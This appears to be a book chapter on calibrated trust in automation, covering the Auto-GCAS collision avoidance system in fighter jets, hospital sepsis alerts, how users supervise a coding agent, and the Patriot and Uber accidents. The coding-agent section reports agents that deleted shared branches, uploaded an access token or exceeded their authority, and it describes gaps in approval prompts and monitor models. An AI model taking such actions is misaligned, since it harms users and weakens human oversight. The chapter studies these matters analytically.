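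The pilots also had bad experiences with older systems that warned them when they were too close to the ground. These systems gave so many unnecessary warnings that some pilots turned them off. An unnecessary pull-up would be worse, because it could ruin an attack or break up a formation.

Some people in the Air Force doubted that good pilots needed help at all. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, heard of a belief that ground collisions weed out the weak. The test pilots they interviewed didn't express this belief themselves, and nearly all of them mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash. But several said that Auto-GCAS would be good for other pilots without mentioning that it might save them too. If, as Lee and Moray argue, people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves,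 pilots this sure of their own skill would rarely choose to hand over control, a problem Auto-GCAS avoids by taking over without waiting for the pilot to choose.

### A limit taken from pilots' own flying

To avoid unnecessary pull-ups, the developers had to find out when a pull-up starts to seem unnecessary. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a jet at 500 feet may be safe in level flight but unable to recover from a steep dive. The developers of Auto-GCAS measured time instead.

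In a 1997 US-Swedish flight-test programme, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up manually when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so earlier or later than they meant to.

Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive pull-up would still clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues report that one equation approximated this limit, and that the limit is the same for every aircraft because each aircraft's agility already determines when that last moment comes.

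Flight research had also shown that a pilot who is aware of her situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery after a warning. Given the two numbers, no warning can work without annoying some pilots.

| Seconds before the last possible pull-up | What happens at that point |
|---|---|
| 2 | A warning must sound by now to give the pilot time to react |
| 1.5 | Pilots begin to accept a recovery as necessary |
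| 0 | An aggressive pull-up only just clears the ground |

A pilot who doesn't know what she is doing needs a warning at 2 seconds, which is half a second too early for a pilot who does. At 600 mph, the jet covers 440 feet in that half second. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can wait until the pilot would agree that it is time to pull up. It also works when the pilot is unconscious and can't respond to a warning.

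Warnings can still be useful. A pilot who never flies near the ground on purpose will seldom hear a needless one, and a warning can save someone who is disoriented but awake. But by this argument, warnings will annoy pilots who fly low as part of their job, who are the most likely to turn them off. The crash record fits this. A study for the Pentagon in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite several generations of ground-warning systems, and that the services could meet a target of halving fighter accidents only by installing Auto-GCAS.

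The 1.5 seconds also determined how accurate the system had to be. The map, the sensors and the software's model of the pull-up all have small errors, so the system has to start the recovery slightly early to be safe. The total allowance for these errors could not exceed 1.5 seconds, a limit the developers call the nuisance budget.

### Three principles in order of priority

The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, to avoid impeding the mission, and to avoid collisions. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, the system should activate only when needed to avoid a collision.

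Even in a system built to prevent collisions, ranking that goal last makes sense if pilots can turn the system off. The developers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Suppose they could have reached 100% by letting it pull up earlier. If the extra interruptions led pilots to switch it off on more than 2% of equally risky flights, that version would have prevented fewer crashes than the one they built.

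In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly left the system's behaviour alone and tried to change how people saw it, with explanations, warnings or practice. The developers of Auto-GCAS instead dealt with under-reliance by finding out what would make a pilot reject the system and designing the system to avoid it. They had the advantage that pilots already knew how to avoid the ground, so the pilots' own flying could set the standard, whereas few users of a diagnostic model could provide such a standard for it.

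### What the test pilots thought

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the first study of trust in Auto-GCAS from 2012 to 2014. His team interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, after they had filled in an online questionnaire. All had flown with the system at least once, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers also watched test missions and went to the pilots' conferences, meals and after-work gatherings.

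Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report that the most important reason pilots trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots said it did not act sooner than they would have. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in testing, recognized its wings-level pull-up from their own training, and could see the manoeuvre coming from a symbol on the display.

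The pilots also chose the highest degree of automation they would be comfortable with, on a ten-level scale that runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything and deciding whether to tell the person. Level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did, was chosen by 64%. No number of pilots out of 15 makes 64%, so some must have skipped the question. Those with the least experience of Auto-GCAS gave the lowest answers. Koltai and colleagues take this as a sign that good experience leads to acceptance, but another possible explanation is that pilots who liked the idea stayed with the programme longer.

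Test pilots described their attitude as "healthy skepticism". They are trained not to trust a new system until it has proved itself in testing. Eleven of them marked their initial trust and their trust at the time of the study on a version of Lee and See's diagram. Most started well below the line of calibrated trust and moved towards it with experience, but were still slightly below it.

The pilots placed themselves on both axes, so the diagram compares how much they trusted the system with how capable they believed it to be. The marks suggest that the pilots' trust followed their beliefs, but this doesn't establish that their trust was calibrated, because a pilot who had badly overestimated Auto-GCAS could still have put her mark exactly on the line. Checking whether the beliefs were right requires the test data.

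Trusting Auto-GCAS slightly too little is sensible, because the system works in the background whatever the pilot thinks of it. She loses nothing as long as she leaves it on, whereas a pilot who trusts it slightly too much may start to fly differently.

### Flying lower because the system is there

The developers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots told the researchers that Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly. Two of the three had worked with it for a long time and had been able to watch others. One pilot said he was more comfortable flying lower because of it.

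Some extra risk-taking would do little harm. If the system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into trouble 50 times as often to be as unsafe as they were without it. But the 98% figure is based on crashes by pilots who didn't have the system. A pilot who deliberately flies at the edge of what the system can handle may get into kinds of trouble that those crashes did not include, and nobody knows how often it would prevent a crash then.

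The symbol on the display makes this worry more concrete. Two arrowheads, which pilots call chevrons, move in from the sides of the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight data, and meet when the system is about to pull up. They are the closest thing in the cockpit to an explanation, and like the explanations in laboratory experiments, they can help or mislead. A pilot who sees a pull-up coming can make her own recovery first, but she can also use the chevrons to gauge how low she can go.

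The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who test aircraft during development generally wanted them off, while those who test them under operational conditions generally wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest settling this with a simulator experiment that compares how low pilots fly in two groups, one with chevrons and one without.

### The engineers

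Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers who had worked on Auto-GCAS and interviewed 12 of them. Thirteen of the 15 were flight-test engineers. They don't fly the aircraft, so they can't get a feel for the system as pilots do. They said they made up for this by being meticulous with data, and they felt responsible for the lives of the test pilots, whose job is to push the system to its limits.

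The engineers were as slow to trust it as the pilots. They said their trust came from test results and their first impression had little effect on how much they eventually trusted it. On the same diagram, they too moved towards the line and finished, on average, slightly below it. The researchers treat this as another case of healthy scepticism.

Twelve of the 15 engineers chose level 7 for themselves, which was also the most common choice among the pilots. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, 46% said level 7. Niedober and colleagues take this to show that the engineers understood the pilots well. That seems generous because, although level 7 was the most common guess, more than half guessed something else.

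The most useful answer came from an engineer who was asked to mark where pilots would put themselves on the diagram and drew two points instead of one, the first for trust that the system would save the aircraft and the second for trust that it would not interfere. A single mark for "trust in Auto-GCAS" mixes these two kinds of trust, which pilots develop in different ways. Every flight without an unwanted pull-up is evidence that the system doesn't interfere, but it gives a pilot almost no evidence about whether the system would save her.

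### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

Test pilots and engineers had helped make the system, which Koltai and colleagues warn may have biased them in its favour. Some other pilots had heard that crashes showed Auto-GCAS didn't work, but none of the aircraft that crashed had it installed. Others thought they had flown with it but had actually used a different system with a similar name.

The Air Force planned a four-year study of operational pilots, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, surveyed 142 fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the system. Trust was related to characteristics of the pilots, what they had learned about the system, and the situation in which they used it, as earlier research on automation would predict. Only about 12% of the pilots, or some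 17 people, had experienced an activation, so the other 125 or so were judging the system without having experienced one.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of the field study. They report that pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. Pilots remained somewhat sceptical, attributed its faults to hardware problems, and trusted it more because it had saved lives. To the researchers' surprise, activations did not seem to damage pilots' reputations. They also found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly on operations, as the test pilots had feared.

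When the hardware is at fault, blaming it is reasonable and keeps one bad sensor from making pilots distrust a sound algorithm. Operators of the simulated milk plant similarly distrusted one component without distrusting the others. But blaming the hardware could also lead pilots to keep trusting an unsound algorithm despite evidence against it. A pilot in flight can't easily tell whether the hardware or the algorithm is at fault, but the squadron that tested Auto-GCAS can. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, the squadron still tests fixes to problems that turn up in the field.

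The researchers' conclusion that pilots "trusted appropriately" is also their interpretation of interviews. Interviews can't show whether a pilot would leave the system on during a low-level attack or fly 200 feet lower because of it, though aircraft records might.

### How many pilots it has saved

The system's first save came over Syria, and the press reported it in February 2015. By September 2016 it had saved four pilots, according to Giardina. The Air Force Research Laboratory later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin now puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

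The latest count is from December 2026, when Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announced that Israel would fit Auto-GCAS to its F-16s and said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). This count may be out of date, because the EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, which appears to date from 2022, already gave 12 F-16s. Either the system has saved no more F-16s since then or the company has stopped updating the number.

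The Air Force Safety Center also credits the system with saving three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin counts only one of these as a save. In one disputed case in 2016, the F-22's version of the system warned the pilot, who recovered by himself. The Safety Center called this a save because he was disoriented and would probably have hit the water or gone below the minimum altitude without the warning. Whether the system saved an aircraft depends on what would have happened without it, which is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious and harder when he was conscious.

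A count of saves also leaves out the failures. To estimate how often the system works, one would need to know how many aircraft hit the ground with it switched on. Even with no failures, 12 successes in a row would be weak evidence for a figure as high as 98%, because a system that worked only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing them. The 98% comes from analysis of past crashes and from testing, and the saves are consistent with it.

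The saves are still impressive. Thirteen people are alive who would probably have died without the system, and other services have noticed. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Why pilots came to trust it

The studies offer at least four explanations for this trust: the system performed well, pilots could understand what it did, pilots helped test it, and colleagues told stories about it. Because all four were present at once, we can't tell from the evidence how much each contributed, though it does limit the effects some of them could have had.

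Taking part in testing can't explain the trust of ordinary pilots, since hardly any of them did. They benefited from the test pilots' involvement because it gave the system its 1.5-second limit, which made it better for everyone who flew it later. Like the donors and volunteers who helped build the food-donation algorithm, the pilots who flew at mountains in 1997 changed the system itself. The Auto-GCAS case suggests that a hospital that wants its doctors to trust a diagnostic system should ask a few of them to help set its alarm threshold, but not that every doctor has to attend a workshop.

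Involving test pilots may also have helped because of their reputation. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they trust a new technology more when another pilot presents it than when a manager or an engineer does. Before they flew Auto-GCAS, the test pilots had trusted it more because they respected the team that built it.

The system's performance explains much of pilots' trust in it, but most pilots who fly regularly learn first-hand only whether it interferes, not whether it saves lives. If 600 F-16s had the system for eight years and it saved 12 of them, a squadron of 24 aircraft would see a save about once in 17 years, which is longer than most pilots stay in a squadron. To judge whether the system saves lives, most pilots therefore have to rely on test results, official counts and what other pilots tell them.

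Stories therefore matter more with Auto-GCAS than with a system that people see succeed or fail every day. Some are very good evidence. Lockheed Martin has published a video, recorded through the head-up display, of a student pilot's jet heading for the ground while he was unconscious and then rolling upright, and any pilot who watches it can see what the system did. Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes test pilots and engineers at Edwards Air Force Base meeting an allied trainee whom the system had saved. But false stories spread in the same way, as the rumours about crashes showed. Stories also favour the system because any pilots it failed probably cannot tell theirs.

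Understandable behaviour is the hardest of the four to assess, because every pilot got the same manoeuvre. It probably helped to keep pilots' trust well placed, whatever its effect on how much they trusted the system. A pilot who knows that Auto-GCAS should pull up only when the ground is seconds away can immediately recognize a mistake if it pulls up in open sky. The system gives no written reasons, but a needless pull-up is visibly wrong, like the maze path that runs through a wall.

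### What the case can't show

The researchers had no comparison group, because everyone they interviewed about Auto-GCAS had the same system and nobody randomly assigned some pilots to fly with chevrons or to hear about saves. The staggered rollout could have partly made up for this. Newer F-16s got the system from 2014, while older ones, many of which the Air National Guard flies, were due to get it around 2020. Researchers could have questioned both groups of pilots at the same time and compared how low they flew, before and after the older jets were fitted.

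Another weakness of the trust diagrams is that the pilots marked their starting point from memory, after the system had proved itself, and people who have come to like something may exaggerate how sceptical they were. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) followed trust over a longer record, reviewing more than 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They criticize static trust models that list factors, and instead examine how changes in those factors raise or lower trust over time.

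Many of the researchers also worked for organizations that had an interest in the system. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for the first study through NASA. Its authors included people from NASA, the Air Force's flight-test centre and the Air Force Research Laboratory, all of which had helped to develop or test Auto-GCAS. Without them, Ho's team probably couldn't have got into the bases or the pilots' social events. The researchers did publish findings that were awkward for the programme, such as pilots flying lower, so the work wasn't simply promotional. Still, pilots may be less frank with interviewers their employer has approved.

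The case can teach only a limited amount about AI, mainly because Auto-GCAS is so simple. It determines whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which has a right answer, using a map and the laws of motion, and it makes one kind of recovery. A learned model that reads X-rays or drafts legal advice produces varied outputs and can fail for reasons its developers never foresaw, and its users can rarely see at once that it was wrong. The pilots' trust also mattered at only two points, when they decided whether to leave the system on and how low to fly, whereas a doctor using AI has to decide whether to trust it with every patient.

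### Calibrated trust in US military testing

Since Auto-GCAS entered service, the US Department of Defense has made calibrated trust an aim of its testing more generally. In 2023 its research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. The centre's 2025 guidebook covers developing and testing autonomous weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office issued a framework for testing human systems integration in AI-enabled equipment, which is the work of fitting the equipment to the people who will operate it.

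Testers of autonomous weapons can also measure how users behave, but the nuisance budget will be harder to copy. Pilots could show when a pull-up comes too early because they pull up all the time and roughly agree on when to do it. Operators may not agree on when a weapon should fire or how sure it should be of its target, and testers can't find out as harmlessly as they could by having pilots fly towards a mountain. Mistakes also harm people other than the operator, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The most important thing to test is whether operators stop the weapon when it has picked the wrong target, and only asking them whether they trust it would not show this.

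## Trust in systems in daily use

Hospitals and software companies use learned models for messier problems than keeping a jet from hitting the ground, and they log how staff respond to each alert or request. These logs cover far more decisions than experiments do, and the people making those decisions have real patients and deadlines. But the logs record what people did, and usually not whether it was right.

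### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Older versions apply a fixed rule, such as two signs of inflammation plus one sign of organ dysfunction, and most of their warnings are false alarms.

Duke University's hospital replaced the fixed rule with Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate each patient's risk. Its developers, Mark Sendak and colleagues, described the work in the 2020 paper *The Human Body Is a Black Box*. To win clinicians over, they defined the problem with the people who would use the system, left the medical decisions to them, and kept collecting their feedback after launch, rather than relying on explanations of the model. They also tested the model on Duke's own patients,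 which avoids the difficulty Watson for Oncology had in Copenhagen.

At Duke, nurses on the rapid response team watched the risk scores and phoned emergency doctors about worrying patients. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 15 of these doctors and nurses about what had helped or hindered the system's use. A doctor who acts on such a call may be trusting the model, the nurse, or both, so how often doctors acted on the calls would not measure their trust in the model, though it could show whether the arrangement worked.

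Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. When it raises an alert, it prompts a clinician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two years at five hospitals.

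| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Patient visits screened | 469,419 |
| Alerts | 31,591 |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 89% (about 28,100) |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated within an hour | 53% |
| Evaluated alerts that a clinician confirmed as sepsis | 38% (about 10,700) |

The 89% is the share of alerts that clinicians evaluated, though *Early warnings, few false alerts* in Becker's Hospital Review called it an adoption rate among physicians and nurses. Evaluating an alert is also not the same as following it, and clinicians dismissed or paused about 17,400 of the alerts they evaluated. The article compared the 89% with about 10% for older tools, which is harsh because Henry and colleagues say that users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

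Clinicians paid attention to TREWS without accepting all of its alerts. Whether their trust was calibrated depends on how many of the 17,400 patients whose alerts they dismissed had sepsis, and how many of the 10,700 whose alerts they confirmed did not. The confirmation rate can't show this because it is based on the clinicians' own judgements.

Adams and colleagues studied patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill they were. But the researchers did not assign patients to a quick or slow response. A well-staffed ward may confirm alerts sooner and also do everything else sooner, which would exaggerate the benefit. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make the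 benefit look smaller than it is. Introducing the system in randomly chosen wards first would have given a fairer comparison.

TREWS does offer a kind of explanation, since its page lists the measurements that went into the model and stars the most important ones. Henry's team interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals between October 2018 and April 2019, and found that they had little time to explore such features. None fully understood the model, and some thought it checked whether measurements crossed fixed thresholds, as the old system had. They did not expect that understanding how it assessed a particular patient would change their decision.

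Clinicians trusted TREWS because they had seen how it behaved with different kinds of patients, colleagues recommended it, and they knew about the studies behind it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies were like the doctor's own, which is the right question to ask about a track record from elsewhere. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were. In Lee and See's terms, the clinicians' trust rested mostly on performance and very little on process.

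A doctor who wrongly thinks that TREWS checks each measurement against a threshold might still dismiss a valid alert. For example, the model might flag a patient because of a combination of measurements that are all just inside the normal range. Being able to examine the patient protects her from this mistake. The clinicians in the experiment with biased models had only a written case and an X-ray, so they had less to check a bad answer against.

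To make that check easier, the developers followed clinicians' advice and had the sepsis system wait for a measurable sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that clinicians would have something to find. The developers of Auto-GCAS similarly delayed the pull-up until a pilot would agree it was necessary. A late pull-up still saves the aircraft, but waiting for organ dysfunction loses some of the early warning that makes a sepsis system useful.

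These accounts probably make the systems look better than the average hospital alert. Henry and colleagues interviewed people who had used TREWS for at least six months and who agreed to talk, so they would have missed anyone who had given up on it. Suchi Saria, the senior researcher, founded and runs Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. Hospitals that switch off a disappointing system have little reason to write a paper about it. Henry's team did report some unwelcome views, including one clinician's fear that many colleagues would let a tool tell them what to do and "stop assessing".

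In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reached a similar view of explanations after fieldwork with scientists and the developers who build their software. She argues that experts first need support, training and continuing contact with the developers, and that explanations should build on these. Her fieldwork and the hospital interviews show what experts say they need, but not whether meeting those needs makes their trust more accurate. Still, people in such different jobs put other reasons for trust ahead of explanations, so explanations seem unlikely to be the main route to trust at work.

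### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, as well as write text. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can approve each request, or let it run without asking and interrupt it if they don't like what they see.

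Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

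That is plausible, but the news site The Decoder summarized the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, because the rate nearly doubled but rose by only about four turns in 100.

The experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who stopped using the agent after bad experiences did not reach that number. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from which users stayed rather than from changes in anyone's trust.

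Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than doubt. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

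Even a rate that counted only corrections would not measure calibration. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns go wrong, and two users each interrupt nine.

| | User who notices problems | User who interrupts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 9 | 9 |
| Interrupted turns that were going wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong turns that ran to the end | 2 | 9 |

Anthropic's data would look the same for both. Telling them apart requires knowing which turns went wrong, including those nobody stopped.

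Anthropic also used its own model to classify sessions from its own product, and privacy rules kept its researchers from reading them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them in Claude Code, by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and the rate stayed stable over the months of data. This is compatible with the rise that Anthropic found, because individual users' rates can change while the overall rate stays steady.

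The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In Baumann's data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Baumann's developers volunteered for a logging tool and may differ from typical users, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's figures were wrong. But it does mean that relying on the agent to stop when it should is risky.

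Interruptions are a small part of what users do. In Baumann's sessions, users corrected or rejected the finished work, or reported that something had failed, after about 46% of their prompts. Letting an agent run and then sending the result back is also supervision, but a count of interruptions would not include it.

The same data offer some rare evidence on whether this supervision goes where it is needed. Baumann's team used a program to check the code for security flaws before and after each change.

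| Who wrote the code that went into the project | Share of agent's code that users kept | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | – | 0.12 |
| User and agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions where it had three times as many flaws, and they pushed back about equally often in all sessions. Their reliance therefore had poor resolution with respect to security. The tasks may have differed, and the program can raise false alarms. But a user could easily miss the difference, since even the highest rate is about one flaw in 2,100 lines. Users object to problems they can see, and a flaw of this kind has no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

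The shift from approving to watching also changes which mistakes a person can prevent. Reviewing finished code works if the damage is in the code, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company where the damage was elsewhere. One agent deleted branches of a project on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token. By the time a user sees such an action, interrupting may be too late. Anthropic's February analysis estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the million actions in its sample.

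Prompts that ask for approval before each action could catch these mistakes if people read them. According to Anthropic, users approve 93% of these prompts. Like the interruption rate, this figure is ambiguous. If nearly everything the agent proposes is harmless, careful users and users who have stopped reading will both approve nearly everything.

Surveys suggest that many people are closer to the second case. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of a risk evidently isn't enough to make people check. (They may also know of more incidents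 because they use agents more.)

Wu's team also found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If agents are better at some kinds of work than others, this looks like low functional specificity, with each developer trusting agents about the same amount whatever the task. The answers are self-reports, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had rushed through the questions.

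*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a less bleak picture, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115. These people said they weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were stricter about sensitive data and destructive commands. Making these distinctions is what good resolution would look like, but they also said they looked less closely under time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired.

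They also describe an experiment by Yan that did have right answers. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, during which the agent sometimes exceeded its authority. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that did so. People who wrote general rules in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than people who had each action reviewed as it came up. Asking for approval is therefore a weak protection, but replacing it with the user's own rules isn't obviously better.

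Anthropic uses a second model to approve actions in the user's place. In the company's own tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company says this is an improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each one carefully. Logs can't show which kind of user someone is, so a company can't use them to tell who would be safer with the second model.

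The best sign that people give agents more freedom where it is deserved comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. Claude took about five actions per prompt from users it rated novices at the task, and about 12 per prompt from experts. There was solid evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. Users who delegated more also got better results, even on the same kind of task. But Claude rated expertise partly by whether users corrected it or it corrected them, so a session that went well may have made its user look like an expert.

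A long run without human input does not show that the user trusted the agent. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a jellyfishresearch report based on one company's customer data, found that people were active for 30% or less of the time in 83% of the longest turns. But the report defines a turn as the stretch between two human inputs, so long turns are bound to have little human activity. Users may have been asleep or waiting for a test to finish.

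Airports measure whether screeners notice weapons by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. A company could test its own staff in the same way, by having an AI agent occasionally make a harmless request that it shouldn't make and counting how often people approve. The company would then know which approvals were mistakes, which it can't tell from ordinary logs.

### Two accidents

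Accident investigators have cases in which the system's answer is known to have been wrong, and they reconstruct what the operator knew at the time in far more detail than a log provides.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because of how the jet was flying. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

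In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had less information from other units than it should have. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

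Instructors had taught the Patriot operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The operators had practised on generic threats rather than the ones they would meet in Iraq, and had not practised spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators across Patriot units had learned to trust its software.

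That training suited the war Patriot's designers had planned for, with many incoming missiles and no time to deliberate. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, making them a poor guide to when to fire even though the system had identified almost every aircraft correctly. This calculation only illustrates the scale, since not every flight passed a battery.

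This was over-reliance by the usual definition, but it is hard to call it a failure of the crew's judgement, because everything on their screen supported the wrong answer. Even a more sceptical crew would have needed a reason to doubt this particular alarm, such as information from a call to headquarters. Telling crews to trust the system less would also have delayed their response to the nine real missiles. Better communications and narrower criteria would have helped them distinguish the false alarm from the real missiles.

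The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had much more information for judging the system. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and lost its record of her movement each time. The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

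The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had trained her for it and banned the use of phones while driving. Before the crash she had ridden the same route dozens of times, so she had mostly practised sitting in a car that drove without needing her help. On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to do anything. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

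The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed the contributing causes to Uber's poor safety culture. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. Its engineers had also programmed the system to wait a second before responding to an emergency, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The system did not alert the operator during that second. Auto-GCAS's developers had solved the same problem through careful timing, but Uber relied on the operator to cover the delay without any warning of it.

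Laboratory studies of complacency had predicted this kind of lapse. But the crash shows only what the operator did, not why. She may have trusted the car too much, in which case showing her its failures might help. Or she may have been bored and given the car little thought, in which case she needs a second operator, a shorter shift or a camera that detects when she looks away.

Investigations begin with a failure, so they can't show how much any one cause raises the risk. Suppose investigators find that operators were looking at a phone in eight out of ten crashes. If operators also look at their phones on eight out of ten uneventful drives, the finding doesn't show that phone use raises the risk of a crash. Similarly, the training that led a Patriot crew to fire on the Tornado also got crews to fire at real missiles in time, but people investigating a shootdown have no reason to count those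 successes.

Uber's cars had cameras that recorded the operators on ordinary drives as well as the fatal one, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings. A random sample would have shown how closely the operators were watching the road, and whether they watched less as the uneventful weeks went by.
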